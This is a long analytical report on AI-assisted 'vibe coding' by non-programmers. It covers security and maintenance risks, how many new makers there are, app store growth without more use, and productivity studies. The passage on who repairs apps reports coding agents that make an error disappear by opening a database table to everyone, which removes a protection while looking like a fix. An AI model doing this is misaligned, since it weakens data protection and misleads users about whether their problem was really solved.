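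Comparing an untrained maker's app with professional software may also be unfair if the maker would otherwise have used a spreadsheet or nothing. The survey gives this argument some support. Non-developers agreed most strongly that they couldn't have built their software otherwise, and 65% used vibe coding for hobby or creative projects, compared with 28% for work. A hobby app that stores no private data can have several flaws without harming anyone.

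Whether an app is riskier than a spreadsheet for the medicine schedule depends on where the data goes. A spreadsheet can easily contain a wrong dose, and someone can email it to the wrong person, but a stranger in another country can't normally query a file on a ward computer as they could an open web database. None of these studies compared the harm from AI-made apps with the harm from the spreadsheets or paper lists they replaced. The nurse could avoid much of the risk by building an app that stores each patient's list only on that patient's phone instead of in a shared database.

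### Who repairs the app

An app can stop working or become unsafe even if nobody edits it, because it depends on a database, a login service and dozens of code packages that other organisations can change.

Supabase changed its default access settings on 30 October 2026. According to Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, web pages can no longer reach new tables by default, but existing tables keep the access they had. The change therefore doesn't protect an older app whose prescriptions are already open to everyone.

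It could also cause a new problem. Suppose the nurse asks an agent in November to add a table of allergies, and the agent follows the old method. The allergy page stays empty, so the nurse asks the agent to fix it. The agent could make the allergies appear by opening the table to all visitors, and the nurse would think the problem was solved. About 8% of the flaws Deng and colleagues found arose this way, when an agent removed a visible error by weakening a protection.

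The companies that make these tools generally don't take responsibility for repairing individual apps. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the public record of a flaw that let strangers read or change the databases of sites made with Lovable. Lovable disputed the record, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Google's terms for AI Studio also make the owner responsible.

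That leaves the maker, who can ask an agent for a repair or pay a developer, but only after finding out that something has changed. A professional team typically has someone who reads the suppliers' notices and installs security updates. Deng and colleagues traced 6% of the flaws to jobs the agent had left to the user, such as updating packages or keeping secret files out of public view. Experienced developers do these jobs routinely, but a beginner may not know they exist.

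Evidence on long-term maintenance is limited. Most of the comparable sources in the review by Siddeeq and colleagues reported that vibe coding made software harder to maintain over time, but the reviewers rated this evidence as weak because some sources reported the opposite. *From Prompting to Verification* cites a difference-in-differences study of open-source projects that had adopted an AI coding agent. Work sped up briefly, but the code became more complex and triggered more automatic warnings, which was associated with slower development later. Those projects had developers to handle these problems, whereas the non-developers in the survey were the most likely to report giving up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

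Makers of small apps can also throw the app away and generate a new one. That works well for a calculator or a party invitation. With the medicine schedule, somebody would have to move the patients' records and set the access rules again, and the new version could have different faults. If the nurse has changed jobs by then, the ward may be unable to log in to the account that runs the app.

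## How many new makers there are and who they are

The number of new makers depends on whether someone counts accounts, people who are active in a given month, people who publish something, or people whose product somebody else uses. Companies mostly announce accounts and projects, which give the largest numbers. If the nurse built the medicine schedule on Lovable before changing jobs, the company's totals would still include the old account and the abandoned app. If the nurse had also tried Replit, the same person would count as a user there too.

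### Accounts, projects and visits

GitHub had more than 180 million users in October 2025, and over 36 million of them had joined in the previous 12 months, according to Heise's *GitHub* (2025). Almost 80% of new users tried the Copilot assistant in their first week. GitHub believes AI contributed to its growth, but early use of Copilot doesn't show that people joined because of AI. The user count also includes people who opened an account just to report a bug in somebody else's program.

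A year later, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reported record numbers of commits (saved changes) and pushes (uploads of those changes). These figures measure activity rather than the number of people, because one person with a coding agent can make dozens of commits in an afternoon.

Replit had over 50 million users in March 2026, according to Data Phoenix's *Replit launches Agent 4*. But the company dates from 2016 and launched its AI agent only in 2024, so many of those users may have signed up to write code by hand. *Replit Reaches $9 Billion Valuation* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports over 40 million users and more than 150,000 paying customers in January 2026, or about four customers for every thousand users. The customer count doesn't measure the number of makers either, because one customer can be a company with hundreds of staff and people can build things without paying. Still, the gap between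 the two figures is large enough that a great many users could have tried Replit once and left.

Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, said in November 2025 that the company was close to 8 million users. The company had reported 2.3 million "active users" in July (*Lovable says it’s nearing 8 million users*, 2025), a count that normally leaves out people who signed up and stopped using the product. Growth over those four months may therefore have been much smaller than the two figures suggest.

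The number of projects is easier to follow over time. *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, 2025) reports Osika's figure of 100,000 new products a day, or 700,000 a week. *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026), written by Lovable's head of growth, gives 1.2 million new projects a week in November 2026, about 70% more. If each project has one maker, at most 1.2 million people start something on Lovable in a week, or 300,000 if each person starts four projects.

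It is harder to tell how many of these makers have an audience. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports that by August 2026 people had created over 60 million projects and Lovable-built apps received more than 900 million visits a month. That is an average of about 15 monthly visits per project. But if 1% of the projects received 90% of the visits, each of those would get 1,350 a month and each of the rest between one and two, which could be the makers checking their own apps. The best measure of new makers would be the number of people who have published an app that somebody else uses, but the companies' headline figures don't include it.

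### What "non-technical" means

Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) found that 80% of the people building on its platform are in "self-identified non-technical roles". This is the most quoted figure on who the new makers are. The Next Web shortened it to 80% who "self-identify as non-technical", but someone in a non-technical role can have technical training, such as a founder who studied computer science and now spends the day talking to investors.

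The newsletter *Replit Bets On Non-Coders* says that 58% of Replit's users are not engineers. This doesn't establish that 29 million of Replit's 50 million users are makers who can't program, because the 58% could refer only to active or paying users, and the newsletter doesn't define an engineer. The non-engineers might include data analysts who write database queries all day and students halfway through a programming degree.

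A survey could identify untrained makers much better by asking whether they had written any code before they first used AI than by asking about degrees, because many earlier makers also lack a relevant degree. In the 2025 edition of State of JS, an online survey of people who use the web language JavaScript, 57% of those who answered the question about degrees had one in a related field, 19% had one in another field, and 23% had none. More than 40% had learned to program without a relevant degree, many of them presumably on the job.

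Lovable's report draws on usage records from January 2025 to May 2026 and on a user survey. *5 Surprising Things We Just Learned About the People Who Use Lovable* (2026) gives the number of respondents as more than 14,300. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a figure like 80% would be under one percentage point. The larger problem is that people who gave up on an app are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it months later. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), a survey of 24,534 developers, has a similar problem. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, weighted the answers by region and employment but still warns that its own customers may have been more likely to respond.

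### How close newcomers already were to technology

Lovable says that nearly two-thirds of its users come from outside the technology industry, from fields such as education, retail and healthcare. People in the industry are still heavily over-represented, because they make up more than a third of Lovable's users but well under a tenth of workers in most countries.

If more than a third of Lovable's users work in technology and only a fifth have technical roles, at least one user in eight must have a nontechnical job in technology, such as sales or recruiting. These people may never have written a program, but they have probably sat in meetings about databases and logins. That background may help, since Thorgeirsson and colleagues found that students with more computing knowledge made better apps even when they couldn't see the code.

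The two-thirds of users from outside the industry may not be new kinds of makers either. Banks, hospitals and retailers have employed programmers for decades, so a user who works in healthcare could be a hospital's database administrator. Occupation is a better guide than industry, and Lovable's fastest-growing groups are founders, designers and salespeople. Most people in these jobs didn't write software before, but many commissioned it, designed its screens or sold it. This evidence suggests that the typical newcomer is more like an experienced product manager than a nurse.

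### Country, gender, age and income

The most careful evidence by country concerns people who publish code on GitHub, most of whom probably knew how to program. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. To get human and AI examples that did the same job, they took human functions, mostly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. They had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new one from the description. Given one human and one AI function, the classifier rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The researchers then ran it on 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024.

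| Country | Estimated share of Python functions written by AI, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

Outside the United States, the estimates come from samples of 2,000 programmers per country. The Chinese estimate is the least certain because many programmers there use a different site, Gitee. The data end just before interactive agents arrived, so the estimates are now far out of date, and the ranking of countries may have changed too.

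These are shares of code, not of people. A 30% share in the United States could mean that every programmer used AI for three functions in ten, or that three in ten programmers used it for all their functions. New GitHub members in the United States used AI for 41% of their functions, compared with 28% for the longest-standing members. Some of the new members may be untrained makers, but many are probably computer science students.

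Users of app builders seem to be spread differently across countries. Lovable's largest groups of paying users are in the United States, Brazil, Europe and India, and some of its fastest growth is in South America and Africa. Fast growth often reflects a low starting point, though. A country that triples from 1,000 users to 3,000 adds 2,000 people, while one that grows from 100,000 to 150,000 adds 50,000.

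Daniotti and colleagues inferred gender from first names and found that American men and women used AI for similar shares of their code. But men greatly outnumber women among software makers in both survey and employment data. Of the people who answered the gender question in State of JS, 93% were men and 6% were women. The survey probably under-represents women, who hold roughly a fifth of software developer jobs in the United States.

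Lovable's summary of its findings gives no breakdown by gender, age or income, so it can't show whether app builders have changed this. A study of ChatGPT use, published by OpenAI and a group of economists in September 2025, gives a hint. Soon after ChatGPT launched, about four in five users with a recognisably male or female first name had a male one. By mid-2025, slightly more than half had a female one. Users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. But only about 4% of messages were about programming, and users with male names were relatively more likely to ask for technical help. So even if half of a tool's users are women, most of the people making software with it could still be men.

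Information on makers' incomes is even weaker. The tools have paying customers in Brazil and India, so they have spread beyond rich countries, but those customers may be well off by local standards. To find out whether AI brings in people who could never have afforded a developer, a survey would have to ask makers about their household income and what they would have done without AI.

### People who make pictures and layouts

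Many more people make images with AI than make apps. OpenAI said that over 130 million people made more than 700 million images in the first week after it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Many were turning family photographs into cartoons. They all count as makers if the term covers anyone who produces an image, but few were doing work a designer would have been paid for.

Canva, a template-based design service, reported about 240 million monthly users in mid-2025. Most are probably not designers, since Canva has always aimed at people without design training. But it already had about 100 million monthly users by late 2022, when AI image tools were only beginning to spread, so a great many of its users would be filling in templates even without AI. The growth since then also reflects new products and wider use in schools and offices.

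Figma reported 13 million monthly users in its July 2025 filing for a stock market listing, and about two-thirds of them were not designers. Developers, who open Figma files to see what they have to build, made up around 30% of users. Others may only comment on a colleague's design. The non-designers are therefore mostly members of software teams, and the filing doesn't show how many of them design anything.

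Adobe has tended to publish how many images and other items its Firefly generator has produced, a total that had passed 22 billion by April 2025. Someone who generates 40 versions of a poster and keeps one adds 40 to that total.

### Building tools at work

Within a year of its launch, Lovable had users at half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By August 2026, the share was nearly two-thirds. Data Phoenix reports a figure of 85% for Replit. A company with 100,000 employees might be counted because ten of them have accounts. The figures therefore show how widely the tools have spread between companies, but give almost no indication of whether a company has adopted them or how many of its employees build software.

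Employees often found Lovable on their own, its co-founder Fabian Hedin said in a talk reported by Constantin (2026) in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*. An employer may therefore have no list of the apps its staff have made or the customer data in them.

Lovable says that the head of product at Nursa, an American company with over 200 employees, built a new product for nursing schools in a weekend, and that Nursa then gave all its staff access to Lovable. Nursa is now cancelling ten software subscriptions as its teams build replacements. Lovable chose this example for a funding announcement, and the head of product plans software for a living.

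Vendors also publish surveys of workplace builders. Retool, which sells software for making internal tools, describes a "new builder profile" among business staff without technical jobs in its *2025 builder report* (2025). A survey that includes only people who already build can't show how common building is. Suppose a vendor surveys 800 American employees who make tools at work and finds that 480 of them, or 60%, are outside the IT department. That result could be the same whether one employee in five builds tools or one in five hundred.

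Many people who build software at work aren't new makers. Projections by Scaffidi and colleagues suggest that millions of Americans already programmed at work without being employed as programmers. An accountant who used to automate a monthly report in a spreadsheet and now has an agent write a small web app for it has only changed tools. To count newcomers, researchers would need to ask the same employees every year what they had built and how.

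### Founders without technical training

Over half of the people in Lovable's survey said they were building a business, and another quarter had a side project they hoped to earn money from. According to the company's August announcement, more than a third of these two groups combined already had some revenue, or a little over a quarter of everyone surveyed. That revenue could be a single $5 sale, and it isn't profit. People with a growing business also have more reason to answer Lovable's survey, so the results may overstate their share.

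Most of the founders in the same announcement already had business experience. Lex Deak, who used Lovable to build the fashion app WNTD, had been starting companies for more than 25 years. Rafael Milagre runs a 54-person company in Brazil that teaches people about AI, and used Lovable for its internal systems, such as customer records and finance. Nico Wittenberg, the closest to a newcomer, had the idea for the travel app AVARA 14 years ago but couldn't afford an engineering team. Wittenberg built it alone with Lovable, and people in more than 100 countries now use it. The announcement doesn't say whether any of the three had studied programming.

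In *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) revisited three businesses that had reported fast growth with Lovable. One, Quicktables, had reported €90,000 in annual recurring revenue after two months. This measure is usually one month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, so the company may have earned about €7,500 in its best month. By September 2026 its owners had quietly sold it. Brodzinski concludes that there are still no real success stories of vibe-coded products. Three cases can't establish that, and most new companies fail however they make their software, but early revenue is a poor sign of whether a business will last.

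If AI let many more people start companies, business registrations might rise. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019, 5.4 million in 2021 and 5.2 million in 2024, according to the US Census Bureau. Nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT existed, during a pandemic in which many people lost jobs, received relief payments or began selling online. App builders became popular only in 2025, so these figures are too early to show their effect, but they do show how much applications can rise for other reasons. Most applications also never lead to a company with employees.

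Solo founders are a more direct sign, because a founder who can't program has usually needed a partner who can. Carta, which manages share ownership records for start-ups, found that the share of new companies with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but so may remote work and the growing supply of freelancers. A solo founder may well be a programmer who no longer needs a salesperson. Carta's customers are also mainly companies that hope to attract investors, so a one-person business selling a small app may not appear in its records.

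A difference-in-differences study could separate some of these causes. It would compare the number of solo founders in fields where an app is most of the product, such as online booking tools, with the number in fields where it isn't, such as plumbing, before and after app builders became popular. Remote work and interest rates might still affect the two groups differently. Researchers would also have to ask founders whether they could program, because business registration forms don't record it.

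## Why more code and more apps have not brought more use

Counts of founders can show how many people are trying to sell software, but not whether anyone uses it. To study use, Demirer and colleagues tracked software from the first lines of code to the customer in May 2026, with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and four app marketplaces.

### From lines of code to releases

Developers on GitHub save their changes as commits. When they finish a piece of work, they open a pull request to ask other people to review its commits before anyone adds them to the main version of the project. Someone may later package the project as a release. If the nurse's medicine schedule were on GitHub, correcting the rule about eye drops might take one commit, and adding a page for allergies might take ten commits in one pull request. The version the ward installs would be a release.

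The researchers used public GitHub records and Microsoft's internal data on Copilot to find when each developer started using a tool. They then ran a matched event study, pairing each adopter with a similar developer who was active on the same date one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable because developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the estimated increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

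| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All tools, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,600% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. Nobody followed one group through all the tools.

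The percentages are averages of each developer's change, so an occasional programmer counts as much as a prolific one. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another goes from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%, from 101 to 112. This matters here because interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter.

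The estimate for releases covers only people who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample, because the calculation divides by each person's earlier output. It therefore measures how much more often these people released software, not how many people AI helped to make a first release. The estimated increase was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero, with wide margins of error, for users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

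Few of these developers are likely to be untrained, since all of them had been active on GitHub for at least 11 weeks before they adopted the tool.

### Checks on the estimates

People may take up a coding tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look effective. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid account with extra features) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers). Commits jumped when people adopted either product, but the increase soon faded to about nothing with GitHub Pro and settled at 23% with Docker. Even if busy periods explain all of Docker's 23%, they would explain only about a fifth of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

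Other checks also suggest that the tools caused most of the increase. Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. The 36% estimate for autocomplete is somewhat higher than the 26% from earlier randomised experiments, but not very different. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

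A larger limitation is that the study covers only public projects. In November 2025, about 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent appeared in public records. They did about 73% of their work with the agent in public, so the data describe them fairly well. The data are much less informative about the other three-quarters of users, who may have been writing private code for employers.

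Agents tend to write wordy code, so the increase in lines exaggerates the increase in useful work. The 30% figure for releases, however, understates the gain if developers with agents put more into each release, because a major new version counts the same as a one-line fix.

### A model of the bottleneck

Someone has to decide whether new code is worth keeping, check it and judge when the whole program is ready. In the production model that Demirer and colleagues use, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with work done at the current one. If the input from the previous stage grows by a factor *A* and the other work stays the same, output grows by

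[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. With an elasticity of 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. With an elasticity above 1, a large enough supply of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is much closer to the shoe example and gives *ρ* = −3.

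Suppose that code and human checking have equal weight, so *θ* is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code gives

(0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

or 21% more output. Ten times as much code gives

(0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26,

or 26% more, and no further amount of code would add anything noticeable. In the same way, an agent could write ten versions of the medicine schedule overnight, but if a pharmacist has one hour to check them, the ward gains little from the last eight.

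The researchers estimate *θ* at 0.75, so code counts for more than in this example, and doubling it raises a stage's output by 43%. But five such steps separate lines of code from releases, and the gain shrinks at each one. If autocomplete produces 228% more lines, the model predicts 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

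With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else improved. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they probably also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

The model supports the idea that human work is the bottleneck, but doesn't prove it. Its close fit for autocomplete is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results. They also assumed both numbers are the same at every stage, and they describe the model as highly stylised. A team that releases software on the first of every month would show the same pattern of more code without more releases, even if its reviewers had time to spare.

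If the idea is right, companies that want more finished software should put their effort into the later stages. As Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests making teams smaller and assigning more people to merge, release and maintain software. An untrained maker like the nurse usually has no team, and would have to do this work alone or skip it.

### More apps without more use

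A release on GitHub may have no users. To measure use, Demirer and colleagues took each month's new apps in each store and added up their ratings or downloads over the next three months.

| Store | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, spring 2026 | Total early use | Share of new apps with very little use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Flat | Rose from 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
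| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | 60,000 | Flat | Rose slightly (up to 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | 13,000 | Falling, as before | Rose from 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |

The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, is an older site for desktop software. New programs didn't appear there any faster, and the researchers had no comparable figures on how much people used them.

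AI agents are a likely cause of the App Store's growth, which accelerated in 2025 as agents spread. Their role in the other stores' growth is less clear. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, from more than 120,000 a month in 2020, so 60,000 a month is only a partial recovery. Growth in Chrome extensions (small programs that add features to the browser) began in 2024, before interactive agents arrived. None of the stores records whether AI wrote an app or whether its maker had any training.

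Total app use has not risen. It normally would have if a few new apps had become huge hits, or if thousands of niche apps had each found a small audience. New apps could still have benefited people who switched from an existing app to one that suited them better, which would leave total use unchanged. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility because a growing share of new apps has almost no users.

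The number of apps that find users can rise even as their share of all new apps falls. If new iPhone apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share that gets at least 10 ratings dropped from 21% to 14%, the number reaching 10 ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Most of the extra apps would still get fewer than 10 ratings, but more people than before may be finding an app that fits an unusual need.

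### The App Store and Apple's response

Estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower show the same contrast across the whole App Store. Sellers (2026) reports in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* that the store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025. Downloads grew by only 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and by 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. These totals include old apps, so on their own they can't show how the new ones did. The number of new apps in the first half of 2026, about 93,000 a month, is close to the figure from Demirer and colleagues.

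The number of new apps was also high before generative AI. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports a record of 890,000 in 2016 and a low of about 420,000 in 2022. The 2025 total was still well below that record, but 2026 is on course to pass a million. TechSpot attributes the current rise mainly to people with little or no coding experience, but gives no count of them.

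Apple has to review all these apps. At its developer conference in June 2026, it said it receives more than 1,000 submissions an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). At that rate, Apple would receive over 4 million submissions in six months, several times the number of new apps. The other submissions are presumably updates, rejected apps and repeat attempts.

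Some developers complain that approval now takes much longer. Apple denies this and told the New York Times that it reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours. Both accounts could be accurate, because with 24,000 submissions a day, the remaining 10% would be 2,400 a day that wait longer than two days. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and let harmful software through.

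Apple spokesman Peter Ajemian said the company was "thrilled to see a new generation of developers" using the latest tools. According to TweakTown, Apple holds every app to the same quality, privacy and security standards, regardless of how it was built. Apple's own programming tool, Xcode, now also includes coding agents.

### Why the new apps attract so few users

Many of the extra apps are probably not very good. When an app cost thousands of dollars to build, people had a strong reason to check whether anyone wanted it before building it. Now makers can publish ideas that would never have justified that cost, so a larger share of apps come from weak ideas. TechSpot also reports complaints about poor copies of well-known apps. But low use doesn't prove low quality, because a good app that nobody has heard of also gets few ratings.

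App makers are finding it harder to get noticed. Glenn Fleishman, a technology writer, receives three to five emails a day about new apps for Apple devices, and fellow writer Jason Snell gets dozens, according to Six Colors' *Sorry, new developers, it’s vibecodetown* (2026). If a reviewer has time to test five apps a week, doubling the number of pitches halves each maker's chance of a review. App store searches have a similar limit, because a phone screen shows only a few results however many apps match.

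Researchers could separate these two explanations by looking at new apps from developers who were already successful before 2025. Those apps should attract as many users as the developers' earlier ones did if the problem is poor quality, but fewer if it is crowding. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between the two with their own data.

People's limited time could also keep total use flat, even if every new app were excellent. Someone who already has a good to-do list app rarely needs another. But people do adopt new kinds of software. According to Schwarzenbach (2026), in *App Store-Umsätze*, worldwide revenue from apps other than games rose 14.6% from a year earlier to $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, driven mainly by generative AI apps. Revenue from games fell 4.5%.

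Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026) reports that revenue from productivity apps in the United States roughly doubled, largely because of general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants may also take users away from small apps, because someone who wants a packing list can ask ChatGPT for one instead of searching an app store. If so, AI is increasing the supply of simple apps while reducing the need for them.

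Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation. Three months is a short time to build an audience, but the researchers measured older apps over the same period. Slow adoption can explain the result only if new apps now take longer to catch on than earlier ones did. That could be true of apps whose makers have never marketed anything, and following the apps of 2025 for another two years would test it. The researchers found similar results with other time windows, though they had barely a year of data on apps made since agents became common.

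Part of the iPhone result may also arise because the researchers used ratings to measure use. Experienced developers often add a pop-up that asks satisfied users for a rating, which an untrained maker may not think to do. This can't explain the results for Google Play and Chrome, where the researchers counted downloads. Poor quality and crowding probably both contribute, and they can reinforce each other, since people who have tried several bad apps have less reason to try another.

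### Software that never reaches a store

The nurse's medicine schedule would not appear in any of these figures. Patients open it from a link, so no app store counts them, and the nurse has no reason to publish it on GitHub. The marketplace data also leave out tools companies build for their own staff. These gaps especially matter for untrained makers, because app builders such as Lovable mainly produce websites, and many of their users are making something for themselves or colleagues.

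Private software can be valuable with very few users. Suppose a script saves an accountant two hours a month, and each hour is worth $40. The script is then worth $960 a year, with one user and no downloads. Ten thousand accountants with similar scripts would gain $9.6 million a year without changing app store totals.

Private software can even make recorded use fall. When a company cancels a subscription because its staff have built a replacement, the supplier loses a customer, though the employees may have a tool that suits them better. But private apps can have the same problems as public ones, and an employee may build a tool that nobody else in the office opens.

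A survey could measure this by asking a random sample of workers which programs they used last week, who made them, and how long the same work took before. Until someone runs one, the store data are good evidence that most new public apps attract little use, but not that most AI-made software is useless. Most people who publish in a store presumably want an audience, but an app someone makes for themselves can be useful without one.

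### Who earns from the extra apps

Companies that sell coding tools get paid whether or not anyone uses the software their customers make. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, passed $2 billion in annualised revenue in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back*. Cursor has to pay other companies out of that revenue for many of the models it offers. Its customers include many professional developers whose work never reaches an app store.

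The evidence on what app makers earn is better. RevenueCat manages subscriptions for more than 115,000 apps, and its *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) also includes market data from the analytics company Appfigures. New subscription apps rose from about 2,000 a month in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026. Yet apps launched in 2025 or later earned only 3% of subscription revenue that month, while those launched before 2020 earned 69%.

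New apps have had less time to collect subscribers, so a large gap is normal. To show that new makers are doing worse than earlier ones did, RevenueCat would have to compare the 3% with the share that equally young apps earned five years ago. The gap is still striking because the newest apps, which share that 3%, far outnumber those of any earlier year in the data.

RevenueCat's figures also allow a rough estimate of what one app might earn. For developers based in North America, the median app turns 2.6% of downloads into paying customers within 35 days, and the median value of a paying customer is $32 in the first year. An app with 1,000 downloads would then have 26 customers and earn

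26 × $32 = $832.

At median rates, an app with 100 downloads would earn about $83, less than the $99 a year Apple charges for a developer account. This figure is approximate because it comes from multiplying two medians. The real figure is probably lower for most new makers, since RevenueCat leaves out apps with very few installs or very little revenue.

If apps launched since the start of 2025 also earned 3% of the $24.4 billion that people spent on non-game apps in the second quarter of 2026, they would have made about $730 million, or $2.9 billion over a year, before the stores took their commission. Cursor's annualised revenue alone was about two-thirds of that annual figure. The new apps' share may well have grown since January, and some earn money from advertising instead, so this comparison shows only the rough scale.

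A few makers do very well. In RevenueCat's data, the median app's monthly subscription revenue grew by 5.3% in a year. Revenue grew by at least 80% for the top quarter of apps and fell by a third or more for the bottom quarter. These figures don't show how many of the fast-growing apps came from untrained makers.

Apple benefits from the increase only if people spend more. It takes a commission on many digital sales, which came to $149 billion in 2025 according to Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026). If each of the 560,000 new apps in early 2026 had come from a new developer paying $99, the fees would have totalled about $55 million, less than 0.04% of those sales. Apple also reports that, among its top 100 apps, those with AI features grew faster than the others. Popular apps that add AI may therefore be worth much more to Apple than hundreds of thousands of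 new apps with no audience.

Jacob Eiting, RevenueCat's chief executive, expects the glut of apps to raise the cost of winning each customer and to make customers leave sooner. He also hopes that cheap software will serve niches that were never worth a developer's time, and that this will eventually bring more people to app stores. Meanwhile, app makers who buy ads to compete will give some of their income to the companies that sell the ads.

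## Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between beginners and experienced programmers

Employers pay most professional programmers to write and maintain code, so these programmers don't need an app to sell well. Their pay depends partly on how much more they can do than a beginner. Experience loses some of its value if AI helps beginners most, but if it helps experienced programmers most, beginners will find it harder to compete, including untrained makers who hope to turn vibe coding into a job.

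### The early evidence from support agents and Copilot

The first large workplace study of generative AI found that it helped weaker workers most, though the workers were customer support agents, not programmers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 agents working for a large company that sells business software. They received an AI assistant that used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to suggest replies during customer chats. Because the agents received it at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

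The AI assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among less skilled agents. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

A likely reason is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, so they had little to learn from it. The weaker agents' messages became more like the stronger agents'. Weaker workers may also follow more of the advice. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%.

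Early experiments with programmers tested Copilot when it was mainly an autocomplete tool. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. If they needed only 44.2% of the time, they could do about 2.26 times as many such tasks in a day. The researchers thought such tools might help people move into software careers. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

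The gain was much smaller in ordinary jobs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The experiments began between September 2022 and October 2023 and gave some developers access to Copilot before others. Developers who used it completed an estimated 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. In another experiment at Accenture, the estimated effect was negative, but layoffs hit 42% of participants and the researchers had no data on who had used Copilot. Including that experiment lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

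Only Microsoft supplied data on how long developers had worked there and how senior they were. A build (last column) turns code into a program that can run.

| Microsoft developers | Increase in pull requests | Increase in commits | Increase in builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Longer time at the company | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Junior job level | 40% | 21% | 29% |
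| Senior job level | 7% | 16% | 13% |

The newer and more junior groups gained more on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If time at Microsoft made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 39% and 13% would still appear by chance about one time in five. The dividing line between newer and longer-serving employees was somewhere between two and four years at the company, so a programmer with 20 years' experience elsewhere who joined in 2021 counts as new. This makes the results weaker evidence about beginners than they first appear.

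### Beginners on GitHub

Daniotti and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about programmers who publish code on GitHub. The version of their study published in *Science* in January 2026 covers 160,097 developers and gives slightly lower estimates of AI use in the United States than the earlier preprint. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) reports AI in 37% of newcomers' code and 27% of veterans' code, compared with 41% and 28% in the preprint.

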